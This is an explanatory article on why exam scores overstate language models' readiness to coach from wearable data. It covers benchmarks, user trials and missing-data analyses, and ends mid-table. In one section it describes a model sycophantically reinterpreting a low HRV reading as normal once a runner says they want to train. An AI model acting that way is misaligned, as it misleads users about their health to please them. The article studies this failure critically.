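# Why exam scores overstate readiness for personalized advice from wearable and sensor data

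## What advice from wearable data requires

Smartwatches, fitness bands and smart rings record pulse, movement and often skin temperature day and night. Software uses these recordings to estimate derived metrics, such as minutes of deep sleep, heart rate variability or a readiness score. Researchers and companies have connected these metrics to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, so that people can ask for advice about them in ordinary language. Language models also do well on practice questions for professional exams in sleep medicine and strength coaching, and developers have cited those scores as a sign that a model is ready to coach. Whether the scores indicate readiness depends on what coaching from sensor data involves.

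Several large companies now offer personalized advice from wearable data. Google released its Health Coach from preview on 19 May 2026; the coach runs on Gemini models and comes with a $9.99-a-month subscription. OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that US users could connect Apple Health data and medical records from July. An Android version followed in November, as Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026). In September, Apple (2026) introduced a readiness score on its newest watches and a redesigned Health app with AI guidance. The app was still in beta testing in early November, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App* (2026).

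### From the sensor to the advice

A hypothetical recreational runner has intervals (short, fast repetitions) planned for today. After waking up, they check their watch and type, "Should I train hard today?"

The watch records light and has no sensor for recovery. Green LEDs on its underside shine into the skin, blood absorbs part of the light, and a detector measures the slight rise and fall in the reflected light with each pulse. Apple's newest watches measure heart rate this way every five seconds.

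Software then finds the individual beats in that signal and computes metrics from them. Heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next, is often used to judge recovery, and higher values generally go with better recovery. In one widely used formula, the software squares the differences between consecutive intervals, averages the squares and takes the square root. For four intervals of 1,000, 1,040, 990 and 1,030 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −50 and 40, and the result is about 44 milliseconds. If the software places the beat between the second and third intervals 60 milliseconds too late, the result rises to about 128. A real night has thousands of intervals, and software discards implausible ones, so a single misplaced beat matters far less, but a loose strap can cause many of them.

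A language model that gives advice from wearable data usually receives a summary rather than the raw light signal from the sensor. An app might summarize a night as heart rate variability of 38 milliseconds, a resting heart rate of 58 beats per minute and 5 hours 50 minutes of sleep. Apple's software also combines recent activity, vital signs and sleep into a readiness score from 0 to 10, with one of four recommendations: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready or Go For It.

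A system also has to check for missing data before it gives advice. If a watch sat on its charger for two of the last seven nights, any weekly average rests on five nights, and the two missing ones may have been unusual (people forget their watches when they travel or go to bed late). *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) argues that even before a system answers how much a person sleeps on average, it has to check that the sleep data exist and, if they don't, tell the person how to get them. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar sorted 27,801 test questions from published benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models, and found that 0.2% concerned data quality.

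An HRV of 38 means little by itself, because healthy people differ widely. The runner's average over the past two months is 52, with most nights between 42 and 62, so 38 is low. But that judgment depends on the period chosen for comparison. If the runner has slept badly for a fortnight and averaged 41 in that time, 38 is ordinary compared with the last two weeks and low compared with the last two months. Both comparisons are correct, but they support different advice.

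A hard session the day before could explain a low overnight HRV, and so could alcohol, a late meal, a hot bedroom, an oncoming infection or poor contact between the watch and the skin. The numbers alone are rarely enough to tell these causes apart. Good advice has to weigh them against the runner's plan and the consequences of a mistake. Moving the intervals to tomorrow does almost no harm, while training hard with a fever could do a good deal. A careful coach would therefore probably ask whether the runner feels ill before giving an answer. If so, the intervals should wait, whatever the HRV was. If the runner feels well but had three beers last night, it is reasonable to start with an easy warm-up and decide after that.

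A multiple-choice question can reach only some of this.

| Step | What a multiple-choice question can test |
| --- | --- |
| Raw signal | Nothing; the case on the page begins after the measurement |
| Derived metric | Knowledge of what the number means, but not whether last night's number is right |
| Daily summary | Arithmetic on printed figures |
| Check for missing data | Very little, since the question writer normally prints everything the answer needs |
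| Comparison with the person's baseline | Reading a comparison whose period the writer has already chosen |
| Possible causes | Recognizing the likeliest cause on a list |
| Advice | The standard recommendation for a case with one best answer |
| Follow-up question | Picking a good question from a list, but not using the reply |

The exam format explains most of the gaps. To give a question one defensible answer, its writer must decide which facts matter and leave out the rest, which already does several of the steps for the candidate. A writer could build a question around missing data and offer "not enough information" as an option. That would help, but the option itself would be a hint, and a real week of watch data has no such hint to prompt the adviser to look for missing data.

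*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025), from a research team at Google, describes a prototype that divides the work along similar lines among three cooperating parts. One interprets a vague request ("Am I getting more fit recently?"), plans a statistical analysis and runs the code for it. Another supplies medical knowledge from authoritative databases. The third holds the coaching conversation, balancing gathering information against giving advice. The team tested the medical knowledge part with board certification and coaching exam questions. It evaluated the analysis using expert-made plans and checks of the code, and the coaching using ratings by users and professional coaches.

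### What a certificate shows in a person

Exams are a sensible way to certify people because certified people also bring training and experience. A doctor who sits the American board exam in sleep medicine has already finished medical school, a residency and a fellowship, and has treated patients under supervision during each. A strength coach who takes a certification exam has usually coached people and seen how they felt the week after. This experience covers much of what the exam leaves out. Knowledge and practical skill also tend to go together in people, since most candidates learn the facts alongside the practice. A model can learn the facts from text alone, so its score doesn't provide the same evidence of practical skill.

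Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that the United States Medical Licensing Examination is a proxy for readiness in humans, much as the SAT is a proxy for success at college, and that examiners refined it over decades by watching how people perform. They see no compelling reason to assume that it works as the same proxy for a language model.

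Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. That ability, called the "construct", is something like medical knowledge or coaching skill that nobody can measure directly. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955 for psychological tests. One way to check construct validity is to compare test scores with an outside result that the ability should produce. Researchers have done this for medical licensing by comparing doctors' exam scores with their later careers.

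Alaa and colleagues tried the same on language models. For each question in MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exam, they searched a large hospital's records for ten notes in which the physician's assessment and plan contained the correct drug or diagnosis. They then measured a model's accuracy on the exam questions, on the hospital cases, and on the hospital cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly. If the exam tested usable knowledge, the last figure would be close to 100%.

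GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the hospital cases. It scored 29% on the cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would get the real case right. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam, at 54%, but higher on the hospital cases, at 48% overall and 56% where it had answered the matching exam question correctly. Across the seven models compared, a correct exam answer was associated with an improvement of 1 to 14 percentage points on the hospital cases.

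These numbers have limitations. The hospital cases came without answer options, which makes any task harder, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to them. The matching was also rough, since two patients on the same drug may pose quite different problems. And the models date from 2023 and 2024; current ones are much stronger. The method could still be applied to wearable data by pairing an exam question about overtraining with several weeks of data from real runners, some of them overtrained, and checking whether models that answer the question correctly also assess the runners correctly.

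### How raters score open-ended advice

The runner's request has no answer key, so people have to judge the reply. Most studies give these raters a rubric, a list of questions for scoring each reply. Each question is called a rubric item, for example "Does the reply take the two missing nights into account?" Raters answer some items with a yes or no and others on a Likert scale, an ordered rating scale that usually runs from 1 to 5 in these studies.

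Such scores mean little unless different raters score the same answer in about the same way, which is called inter-rater agreement. A simple percentage overstates it. If two coaches each judge 100 replies and call 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe, they might agree on 88 replies, 84 that both call safe and four that both call unsafe. But if they assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, so it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

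For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, with the rest coming from the raters. Suppose one coach scores three replies 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous colleague scores them 3, 4 and 5. The ICC for consistency is 1, because both coaches put the same gaps between the replies. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67, because it counts the second coach's generosity as disagreement. Readers therefore can't fully interpret an ICC unless the study says which version it used.

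Both measures are less informative when nearly every answer gets a high mark, because scores so close to the maximum can't reflect real differences in quality. This is called the ceiling effect. If raters give almost everything a 4 or a 5, an excellent adviser and a merely fluent one might average 4.7 and 4.6. The ICC also tends to fall, because scores hardly vary between answers and most of the remaining variation is noise from the raters.

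Because expert time is expensive, many developers use an automatic grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. Xu and Heydari's team trained one to score their prototype's analysis plans, using 354 pairs of requests and plans from ten data scientists. Its rubric included whether the data were sufficient to answer the question. The prototype's plans scored 75.6%, against 53.7% for the base model, the general language model before the team added tools and agents. Human data scientists also rated plans. An automatic grader needs that kind of comparison with people, because its scores could otherwise reflect its own biases. Such checks seem uncommon. Of the four benchmarks whose scoring Mirhosseini and Sefidgar examined, only HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, came with a test of its scoring method.

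### Three ways the advice can fail

A reply to the runner can be fluent and accurate about general physiology and still be bad advice. Three failures of this kind matter most for wearable data. Exam scores reveal little about them because exam questions provide clean data about fictional patients and involve no user hoping for a particular answer.

An inference is overconfident when it is stated more firmly than the sensor's accuracy and the amount of data allow. The runner might read, "Your body has not recovered from Tuesday's session." That could be true, but the evidence is a low reading on one night in a week with two nights missing, and the hot bedroom would explain it just as well.

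Spurious personalization is advice that mentions a person's data but would be much the same for someone else, or that rests on a chance pattern or an invented detail. For example, "With your HRV at 38, aim for seven to nine hours of sleep and drink plenty of water" is spurious because someone with an HRV of 90 would get the same advice.

Sycophancy toward goals means changing the interpretation of the data, or the advice, to fit what the user wants to do. Suppose the runner adds, "My race is in three weeks and I'd really like to get these intervals in." The model had just interpreted the HRV of 38 as a sign of fatigue, but now it calls the reading normal night-to-night variation and recommends the session. The race is a fair reason to reconsider the plan, and some runners would knowingly accept the extra risk, but it doesn't change what last night's HRV meant.

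## What certification-style exams show

In June 2024, Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google reported in *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* that a language model had outscored human experts on practice exams in sleep medicine and strength coaching. They built the model, PH-LLM, by fine-tuning Gemini Ultra 1.0, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, on 757 written case studies of people's watch data. They gave both models the same two sets of multiple-choice questions.

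The 629 sleep questions came from BoardVitals, which sells question banks to doctors preparing for the American board exam in sleep medicine or renewing their certification. The 99 fitness questions came from preparation material for the Certified Strength and Conditioning Specialist exam, which strength coaches take. Each question had up to five options and one correct answer. For comparison, five athletic trainers with an average of 13.8 years' experience answered the fitness questions. Five sleep specialists with an average of 25 years' experience answered 204 of the sleep questions, a subset that matched the full set in topic and difficulty.

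| | Sleep medicine | Strength and conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PH-LLM | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 77% | 88% |
| Experts | 76% | 71% |
| Approximate pass mark | 70% | 70% |

*A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the same scores for PH-LLM and the experts as the earlier version. The number of questions is less certain. Xu and Heydari's team, which reused the question sets, attributes 634 sleep questions and 542 fitness questions to the PH-LLM project, so the fitness set in particular seems to have grown after 2024.

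The press treated the scores as a measure of coaching ability. In *Google Gemini proves a better health coach than humans*, VentureBeat wrote that the model "is outperforming humans when it comes to sleep and fitness advice."

### How big the lead is

A score on 629 questions estimates how the model would do on all similar questions, and it depends partly on which ones the team happened to collect. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A score of 79% on 629 questions has a margin of about 3 points. The fitness score of 88% has a margin of about 6 points if it comes from 99 questions, or a little under 3 if it comes from the larger set. The sleep experts' 76% on 204 questions has a margin of about 6 points.

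The 3-point lead in sleep medicine could easily be chance. The 17-point lead in fitness is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but only five people sat each exam, and a different five might have scored differently. If individual trainers' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points (a guess, for illustration), the average of five would have a margin of error of about 10 points. PH-LLM would still be ahead of the trainers, but the size of its lead would be imprecise.

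PH-LLM's lead on the sleep questions also depends on how it was prompted. The prompt included two worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the team ran each question five times and combined the answers (self-consistency). Without the worked examples, PH-LLM scored 75% on the sleep questions, one point below the experts. On the fitness questions, a single run with step-by-step reasoning scored 84% instead of 88%. These methods are legitimate, and people also do better on exams whose format they know, but a change in prompting can account for a gap of 3 or 4 points.

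(One of the team's two showcase examples of a correct answer is a poor illustration for the same reason. It is a question about jet lag before a trip to the West Coast, and it is a reworded copy of a worked example in the prompt. PH-LLM's explanation repeats the example's almost word for word. One question out of 629 makes no difference to the score.)

BoardVitals records how many of its human users answer each question correctly, so Cosentino and colleagues could sort the sleep questions by difficulty.

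| Share of human test takers who were right | Questions | Experts | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | PH-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90–100% (easy) | 214 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 75–90% (medium) | 204 | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| 0–75% (hard) | 211 | 53% | 55% | 57% |

Weighting PH-LLM's three scores by the number of questions gives about 77%, slightly below the reported 79%, so the breakdown may come from a different run. Still, both models did worst on the questions that people found hard, and neither differed much from the experts in any difficulty band. The experts' scores in each band are based on roughly 70 questions, so differences of 4 or 5 points mean little.

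On the easy questions, which at least 90% of BoardVitals users get right, specialists with 25 years of experience scored 90%, no better than people revising for the exam. One would expect this result if the questions reward recent study more than long practice.

### Why experienced trainers nearly failed

The trainers' average score of 71% is harder to discount. It was one point above the pass mark, which suggests that one or two of the five scored below it, even though they had advanced degrees and more than a decade of experience working with athletes.

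Part of the reason may be that athletic trainers in the United States mostly prevent and treat sports injuries, while the certification is for people who design strength programs. The content of the questions probably matters more. One asks which type of muscle action occurs in the erector spinae, the muscles along the spine, when a gymnast does a push-up. Another asks for the shoulder movement and plane of action in a tennis backhand (PH-LLM got the plane right and the movement wrong). A trainer learns such terms for the exam and can then work for years without needing them, and someone deciding whether a tired runner should do intervals today doesn't need them either.

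It is also possible that the trainers knew less than they should have. If 71% means that a person is barely competent, the study's coaching grades are hard to trust, because people with very similar backgrounds wrote its model coaching answers and graded everyone else's. The other possibility is that someone with that score can still judge coaching well, which would mean the exam doesn't measure what makes them a good judge. This fits the rest of the study better, because PH-LLM's 17-point exam lead disappeared when raters compared its fitness advice with advice by experts and scored the two about the same.

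Fine-tuning on case studies with watch data was meant to improve PH-LLM's advice. It slightly raised the ratings of the model's sleep advice, but the fitness exam score stayed at the base model's 88%. That score mostly reflects facts the base model had learned from ordinary text before fine-tuning.

The sleep exam is similarly mismatched with wearable coaching. Roughly half of its questions concern normal sleep, insomnia and the timing of sleep, the subjects watch users are most likely to ask about. The others cover disorders such as sleep apnea, sleepwalking and narcolepsy-like sleepiness. One question PH-LLM missed is about scoring the lightest stage of sleep in a patient whose brain waves lack the usual resting rhythm. Sleep laboratories need that knowledge, but it has little use in coaching based on a watch, which doesn't record brain waves.

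### Larger and newer exams

Xu and Heydari's team used a broader exam to test the part of its prototype that supplies medical knowledge. It added 570 endocrinology questions and 399 cardiology questions to the sleep and fitness sets, for 2,145 in all. The base model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 81.8%, and the prototype scored 83.6% with web search and access to medical databases.

The team tested that difference with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. The reported odds ratio of 1.67 means that for every three questions only the base model got right, there were five that only the prototype got right. Together with the 1.8-point difference, this implies that the added tools corrected about 97 wrong answers and made about 58 right answers wrong. The improvement is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002) but small.

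Newer models score much higher, though on different questions. *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* (Koç, Ataş and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in September 2025 on 197 new questions written by two sleep specialists. Each model answered every question three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.9%, Claude Opus 4 93.9% and GPT-4o 93.4%. The paper used 80% as its reference for certification, which PH-LLM's 79% in 2024 would have narrowly missed. The 70% in the Google study is only the score at which BoardVitals users earn continuing-education credit.

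Some of the apparent progress since 2024 probably comes from the new questions being easier, however. GPT-3.5, a model from the first months of ChatGPT, scored 84.8% on them, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 68.1% on a different set of sleep board questions in an earlier study that Koç and colleagues cite. Models have improved a good deal since September 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only eight of the new questions, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

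Comparable results for the certification exams of health coaches and dietitians are hard to find. This gap matters because their work is closer to what a wearable coach does than sleep medicine is. *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge* compares chatbots with dietetics students, but it uses a questionnaire about general nutrition knowledge rather than a dietitian's exam.

### What happens when the questions change

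If a high score reflects knowledge that a model can use, the score should stay high when the form of the questions changes. Several teams have tested this with medical exams.

The simplest change is to remove the answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, on public medical question sets in September 2026. The best model scored 94.7% on questions from the American licensing exam. When the models had to write their own answers, average accuracy across the question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell most for the two models that Google had specialized for medicine.

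Lucky guesses explain only about 6 points of the 31-point gap. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks one of four options at random for the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.823, which gives *k* of about 0.76. Some of the remaining 25 points are probably an artifact, because exam questions don't always make sense without their options (one of PH-LLM's sleep questions ends with "Which of the following statements is correct?") and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to decide whether each free answer matched the key. But artifacts are unlikely to explain all 25 points. Models, like people, find it easier to recognize the right answer in a list than to produce it, and someone asking about last night's sleep doesn't provide a list of possible answers.

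*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a test of models on 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that come with an image, such as a scan. Without the images, GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make the questions easier because the right answer stands out, and it did when the models could see the images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell to 20%. It had apparently been relying on associations between each question and its usual options, which help only on exams.

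A third kind of change is closest to the problem of missing watch data. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) altered exam questions so that no option was correct and the model had to abstain, as a wearable coach must when a user asks about a night the watch missed. Accuracy dropped substantially for every model except one. It also dropped when questions asked models to judge several statements instead of picking one answer.

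Some evidence suggests that exam scores reflect medical knowledge and not mainly recall of the test, even though the question sets are public and a model might have memorized them during training. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded for about one question in four, which suggests that many of the questions were in their training data. But they were just as accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. This check is indirect, since a model might infer a question from distinctive options, or fail to reproduce one it had trained on. Koç and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion with new questions, which no model could have trained on.

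The knowledge seems to be real, but models have trouble using it to give good answers when conditions are less tidy than an exam's. Alaa and colleagues showed this for doctors' notes in hospital cases, where a correct exam answer barely predicted a correct assessment.

### A model alone and a model with a user

In each of these experiments, a researcher still wrote the input, but a user of a wearable coach has to decide what to type and how to interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied both tasks in a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK.

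Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Each participant read one or two scenarios, decided what to do and named the conditions behind the decision. Three groups chatted with a language model for help. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website they trusted.

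When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose correctly about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

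The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, from above 90% to about 70%, came mainly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the opening message left out important information in 16 of them, though in seven of those the person added symptoms later. The second loss was bigger. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a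 brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got the suggestion to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether exam scores predicted how well people did when using the models. They picked 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also tried having another language model play the patient instead of recruiting people. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were at best a weak guide to which scenarios people would find difficult.

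These numbers may not apply directly to wearables. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with models that are now far behind, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also imagining an illness they had read about. A wearable coach receives much of its information automatically, including last night's heart rate variability, but it still depends on the runner to mention three beers or a sore throat. The second loss could be just as large with a watch, since a coach that offers four possible reasons for a bad night leaves the user to choose among them.

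Users with some medical training may do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which findings to report and can dismiss an implausible suggestion. If that explains the difference between the two trials, a wearable coach would help a sports physician more than it would help the patients who buy the watches.

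### What exams are still good for

Exams are still useful. They take less work than any other way of testing a health adviser. Koç and colleagues collected 5,319 answers from nine models in eleven days through ordinary web pages, whereas Xu and Heydari's evaluation took about 1,350 hours of human work. Exams are also objective, because raters have nothing to interpret once the answer key is fixed. The two specialists who wrote Koç and colleagues' questions worked out the answers independently and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.91. Anyone can rerun the test on a new model and compare the results.

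Knowledge does matter. A model that treats a rising resting heart rate as a sign of recovery will give bad advice even if it takes full account of what the user says, and a few hundred exam questions will quickly reveal the error. Cosentino and colleagues used their exams this way before they built anything. They tested three sizes of Gemini and a medical model, Med-PaLM 2, and continued with the highest scorer. In late 2024, such a screen would have excluded most models in some specialties. *Poor Performance of Large Language Models Based on the Diabetes and Endocrinology Specialty Certificate Examination of the United Kingdom* reports that only one of seven systems, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached the usual pass mark of about 65%.

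The largest models now pass such exams easily, so a pass no longer reveals much about them. The exams are still useful for screening small models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, each company's smaller model scored on average 8.7 points below its larger one, and only two of the six smaller models matched human experts on the licensing exam. A company that wanted to keep health data on the phone would have to use roughly that kind of model, and should know what it gets wrong before anyone asks it about their sleep.

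A developer can reasonably drop a model that fails the exams, but one that passes must still handle a real week of data. Results from the Gemini 2.0 family are a reason for caution. The Pro model scored 81.8% on the exams, but when the smaller Flash model planned analyses of watch data without the prototype's help, it scored 5.3% for checking whether there were enough data to answer the question.

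## Tests with answers that can be computed

That 5.3% comes from a test in which the model had to work out how to analyze someone's records. Such tests are closer to coaching than an exam is, because the model has to find the relevant numbers before it can interpret them. People can still check the result. Xu and Heydari's team split the job into planning an analysis and writing the code for it, and tested each separately.

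### Planning the analysis and writing the code

In the planning test, the model got a vague request, such as one about getting fitter, and had to describe an analysis in words: which measures represent fitness, which months to compare, how to clean the data and which statistical test to use. An automatic grader scored each plan on a 26-item rubric and could deduct up to 16 points for errors and omissions.

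For the coding test, seven data scientists rewrote 25 highly rated plans as exact specifications. They then wrote 173 unit tests, small programs that run the model's code on prepared data and compare the output with the right answer.

Both tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the base model. The prototype added instructions and a fixed sequence of steps, and it could retry code that crashed.

| | Base model | Prototype |
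| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan, overall score | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Plan, checking for enough data | 5.3% | 66.5% |
| Code, unit tests passed at first attempt | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| Code, data-handling errors | 25.4% | 11.0% |

A plan earned the marks for data sufficiency only if it checked whether the tables had enough rows and enough filled-in cells for the intended analysis. The base model almost never planned this check, although it did well at choosing statistical tests. The prototype was not significantly better at choosing tests.

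This looks more like a default behavior than an inability, because the prototype's large gain came from added structure, not retraining. But the prototype still lost a third of the marks for this check. The records were also tidier than most people's, because the team asked participants to wear their device on at least three of every four days and removed people with short or unreliable wearing periods.

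Retrying helped the code only a little. After up to five retries, the prototype passed 79.0% of the 173 unit tests and failed about 36. It retries only when it gets an error message, so it doesn't retry code that runs without an error but returns the wrong number, and a user would never notice that failure either.

The same model family scored 81.8% on the exam questions, but the exam and planning scores can't be directly compared because they are calculated differently. The exam score is the share of right answers, including lucky guesses. Each plan starts with full marks and loses points, so a score of 53.7% doesn't mean that about half of the plans were right. The models may also differ. The team describes the base model used for the exam only as the "same backbone" as the prototype's medical part, and names Gemini 2.0 Pro in another test of that part. If the team also used Pro for the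 exam, the exam score comes from a larger model than the plans do. It is safer to compare scores within the planning test, where one model did well at choosing a method but very badly at checking the data.

### A month with eleven missing nights

Suppose the runner asks, "How much did I sleep on average last month?" The runner takes the watch off to go out, so it recorded only 19 of the 30 nights, including 18 of the 22 weeknights but just 1 of the 8 weekend nights. Sleep averaged 6 hours 20 minutes on the recorded weeknights and was 8 hours 20 minutes on the recorded weekend night.

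The recorded nights average (18 × 380 + 500) / 19, or about 386 minutes (6 hours 26 minutes). Pandas, the usual Python library for tables, skips empty cells by default when computing an average, so a simple script would return this number without warning. Whether it is a good estimate for the month depends on the unrecorded nights.

| Assumption about the missing nights | Average for all 30 nights |
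| --- | --- |
| They resemble the recorded nights as a whole | 6 h 26 min |
| Weeknights resemble weeknights, and weekend nights resemble the one on record | 6 h 52 min |
| Weeknights resemble weeknights, and weekend nights were late ones of 5 hours | 6 h 05 min |

The last two assumptions are at least as plausible as the first, and their results differ by 47 minutes. A margin of error computed from the 19 nights wouldn't help, because the usual formula assumes the missing nights are random, and most of them are weekend nights.

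A good reply would answer the part of the question the data can support. The runner averaged 6 hours 20 minutes on weeknights, and that figure is fairly reliable because 18 of 22 weeknights were recorded. Only one weekend night was recorded, so the reply should say that the monthly average is unknown and perhaps ask how the runner usually sleeps on Saturdays.

Counting recorded nights isn't enough to get the right answer. A plan that required at least 15 recorded nights would probably earn marks for checking the amount of data, but it would still return 6 hours 26 minutes. The model also has to identify which nights are missing and consider why.

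### Computing over long records

Several newer tests use longer records and stronger models. In *WearableQA* (2026), Lee, Chen and colleagues at Meta and the Korean university KAIST built 4,084 multiple-choice questions from the records of 200 real people. Each question comes with up to 500 days of daily measurements, such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps. There are ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. About two-thirds are data questions, such as how long a measurement took to return to normal. The rest are health questions about what a pattern implies, and many also draw on blood tests. Programs computed the right answers from the measurements.

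| Model | Data questions | Health questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.9% | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 53.5% | 34.7% |

All fourteen models except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on health questions than on data questions. This fits the contrast between exams and analysis plans, as most models are better at interpreting patterns than at finding them. But letting GPT-5.4 run Python code raised its score by 28 points on the data questions and only 5 on the health questions. Much of its trouble with data was therefore arithmetic over long columns of numbers, which software does reliably. Any serious product would let its model run code or call a calculator, so the scores without Python understate what a good coach could compute.

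Some kinds of question stayed hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.4% on counting unusual episodes in a record but 35.9% on recovery times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on questions that required predicting one signal from another, at 40.5%.

Some measurements go together for everyone, such as steps and active calories. Others are linked in one person's data but not in another's, such as resting heart rate and stress. Lee and colleagues selected pairs of both types with equally strong links and asked models to judge how strong each link was. GPT-5.4 was right for 63% of the pairs that always go together and 15% of the personal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88% to 36%. These two models seem to have answered largely from what is true of people in general. A coach that did the same would offer spurious personalization, which is stock advice with the user's numbers in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had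 almost no gap, at 98% and 94%. The personal pairs were few, however, and the margins of error for some models reached 16 points.

In an early version of the test, steps and active calories were so often the most strongly linked pair that models could answer many questions without seeing the record. The team fixed this, and the final questions require the data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.2% with the daily measurements and 17.3% without them.

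Lee and colleagues also needed every question to have one defensible answer. For questions about linked measurements, they kept only correlations of at least 0.5 that had the same sign in both halves of a 28-day window. When there were several options, the correct one had to beat the others by a margin of 0.15. The pattern also had to reappear in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the days. For questions based on published research, they discarded people whose data were ambiguous. This makes the answer key trustworthy, but it excludes people for whom the correct answer is that there is no clear pattern. A model that always names a strongest link could get full marks on this test. In a product, it would name one for every user, including those whose data show only chance variation.

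*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a month of diet, sleep, activity and mood records from 100 people. It has 22,573 questions generated from templates, with answers computed by database queries. Each model was tested in two ways, once with the person's data in the prompt and once with the model writing its own database query. The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 58.9% with the data in the prompt and 55.7% with its own queries.

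GPT-4o's results suggest that the difficulty lies in retrieving the right data. It scored 57.0% when given the data and 34.7% when it had to retrieve them. Its queries returned the right records for 36% of the questions, and it answered 96% of those correctly. A wearable coach with years of history also has to retrieve data selectively, because the full record is too long to read for every question. The overall scores are less relevant to coaching, since four in ten questions compare several people, and most of the models are small or date from 2024 and 2025.

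### Where the newest models stand

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, November 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. The researchers work at Sports Vision AI and were testing their own product, which does the calculations in fixed code and passes the model a short summary. For comparison, they also gave each model the whole 45-day record in its prompt, and those results are the best evidence about the models themselves.

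The team invented ten people so that it would know the true values, and it built common faults into most of the records. One person had five days without data. Another person's watch hadn't synced for three days, and a third carried a phone that counted many of the same steps as the watch. There were ten questions about each person, such as how many steps they had taken in the past week.

Kodathala and colleagues also gave the models questions from PHIA, an earlier Google project in which a model writes and runs code to analyze wearable data. PHIA comes with 4,000 questions about four synthetic users, and the team chose 120 that their product should be able to answer.

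| Model, with the whole record in the prompt | Ten invented people | PHIA, questions as worded | PHIA, original answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 67% | 57% |
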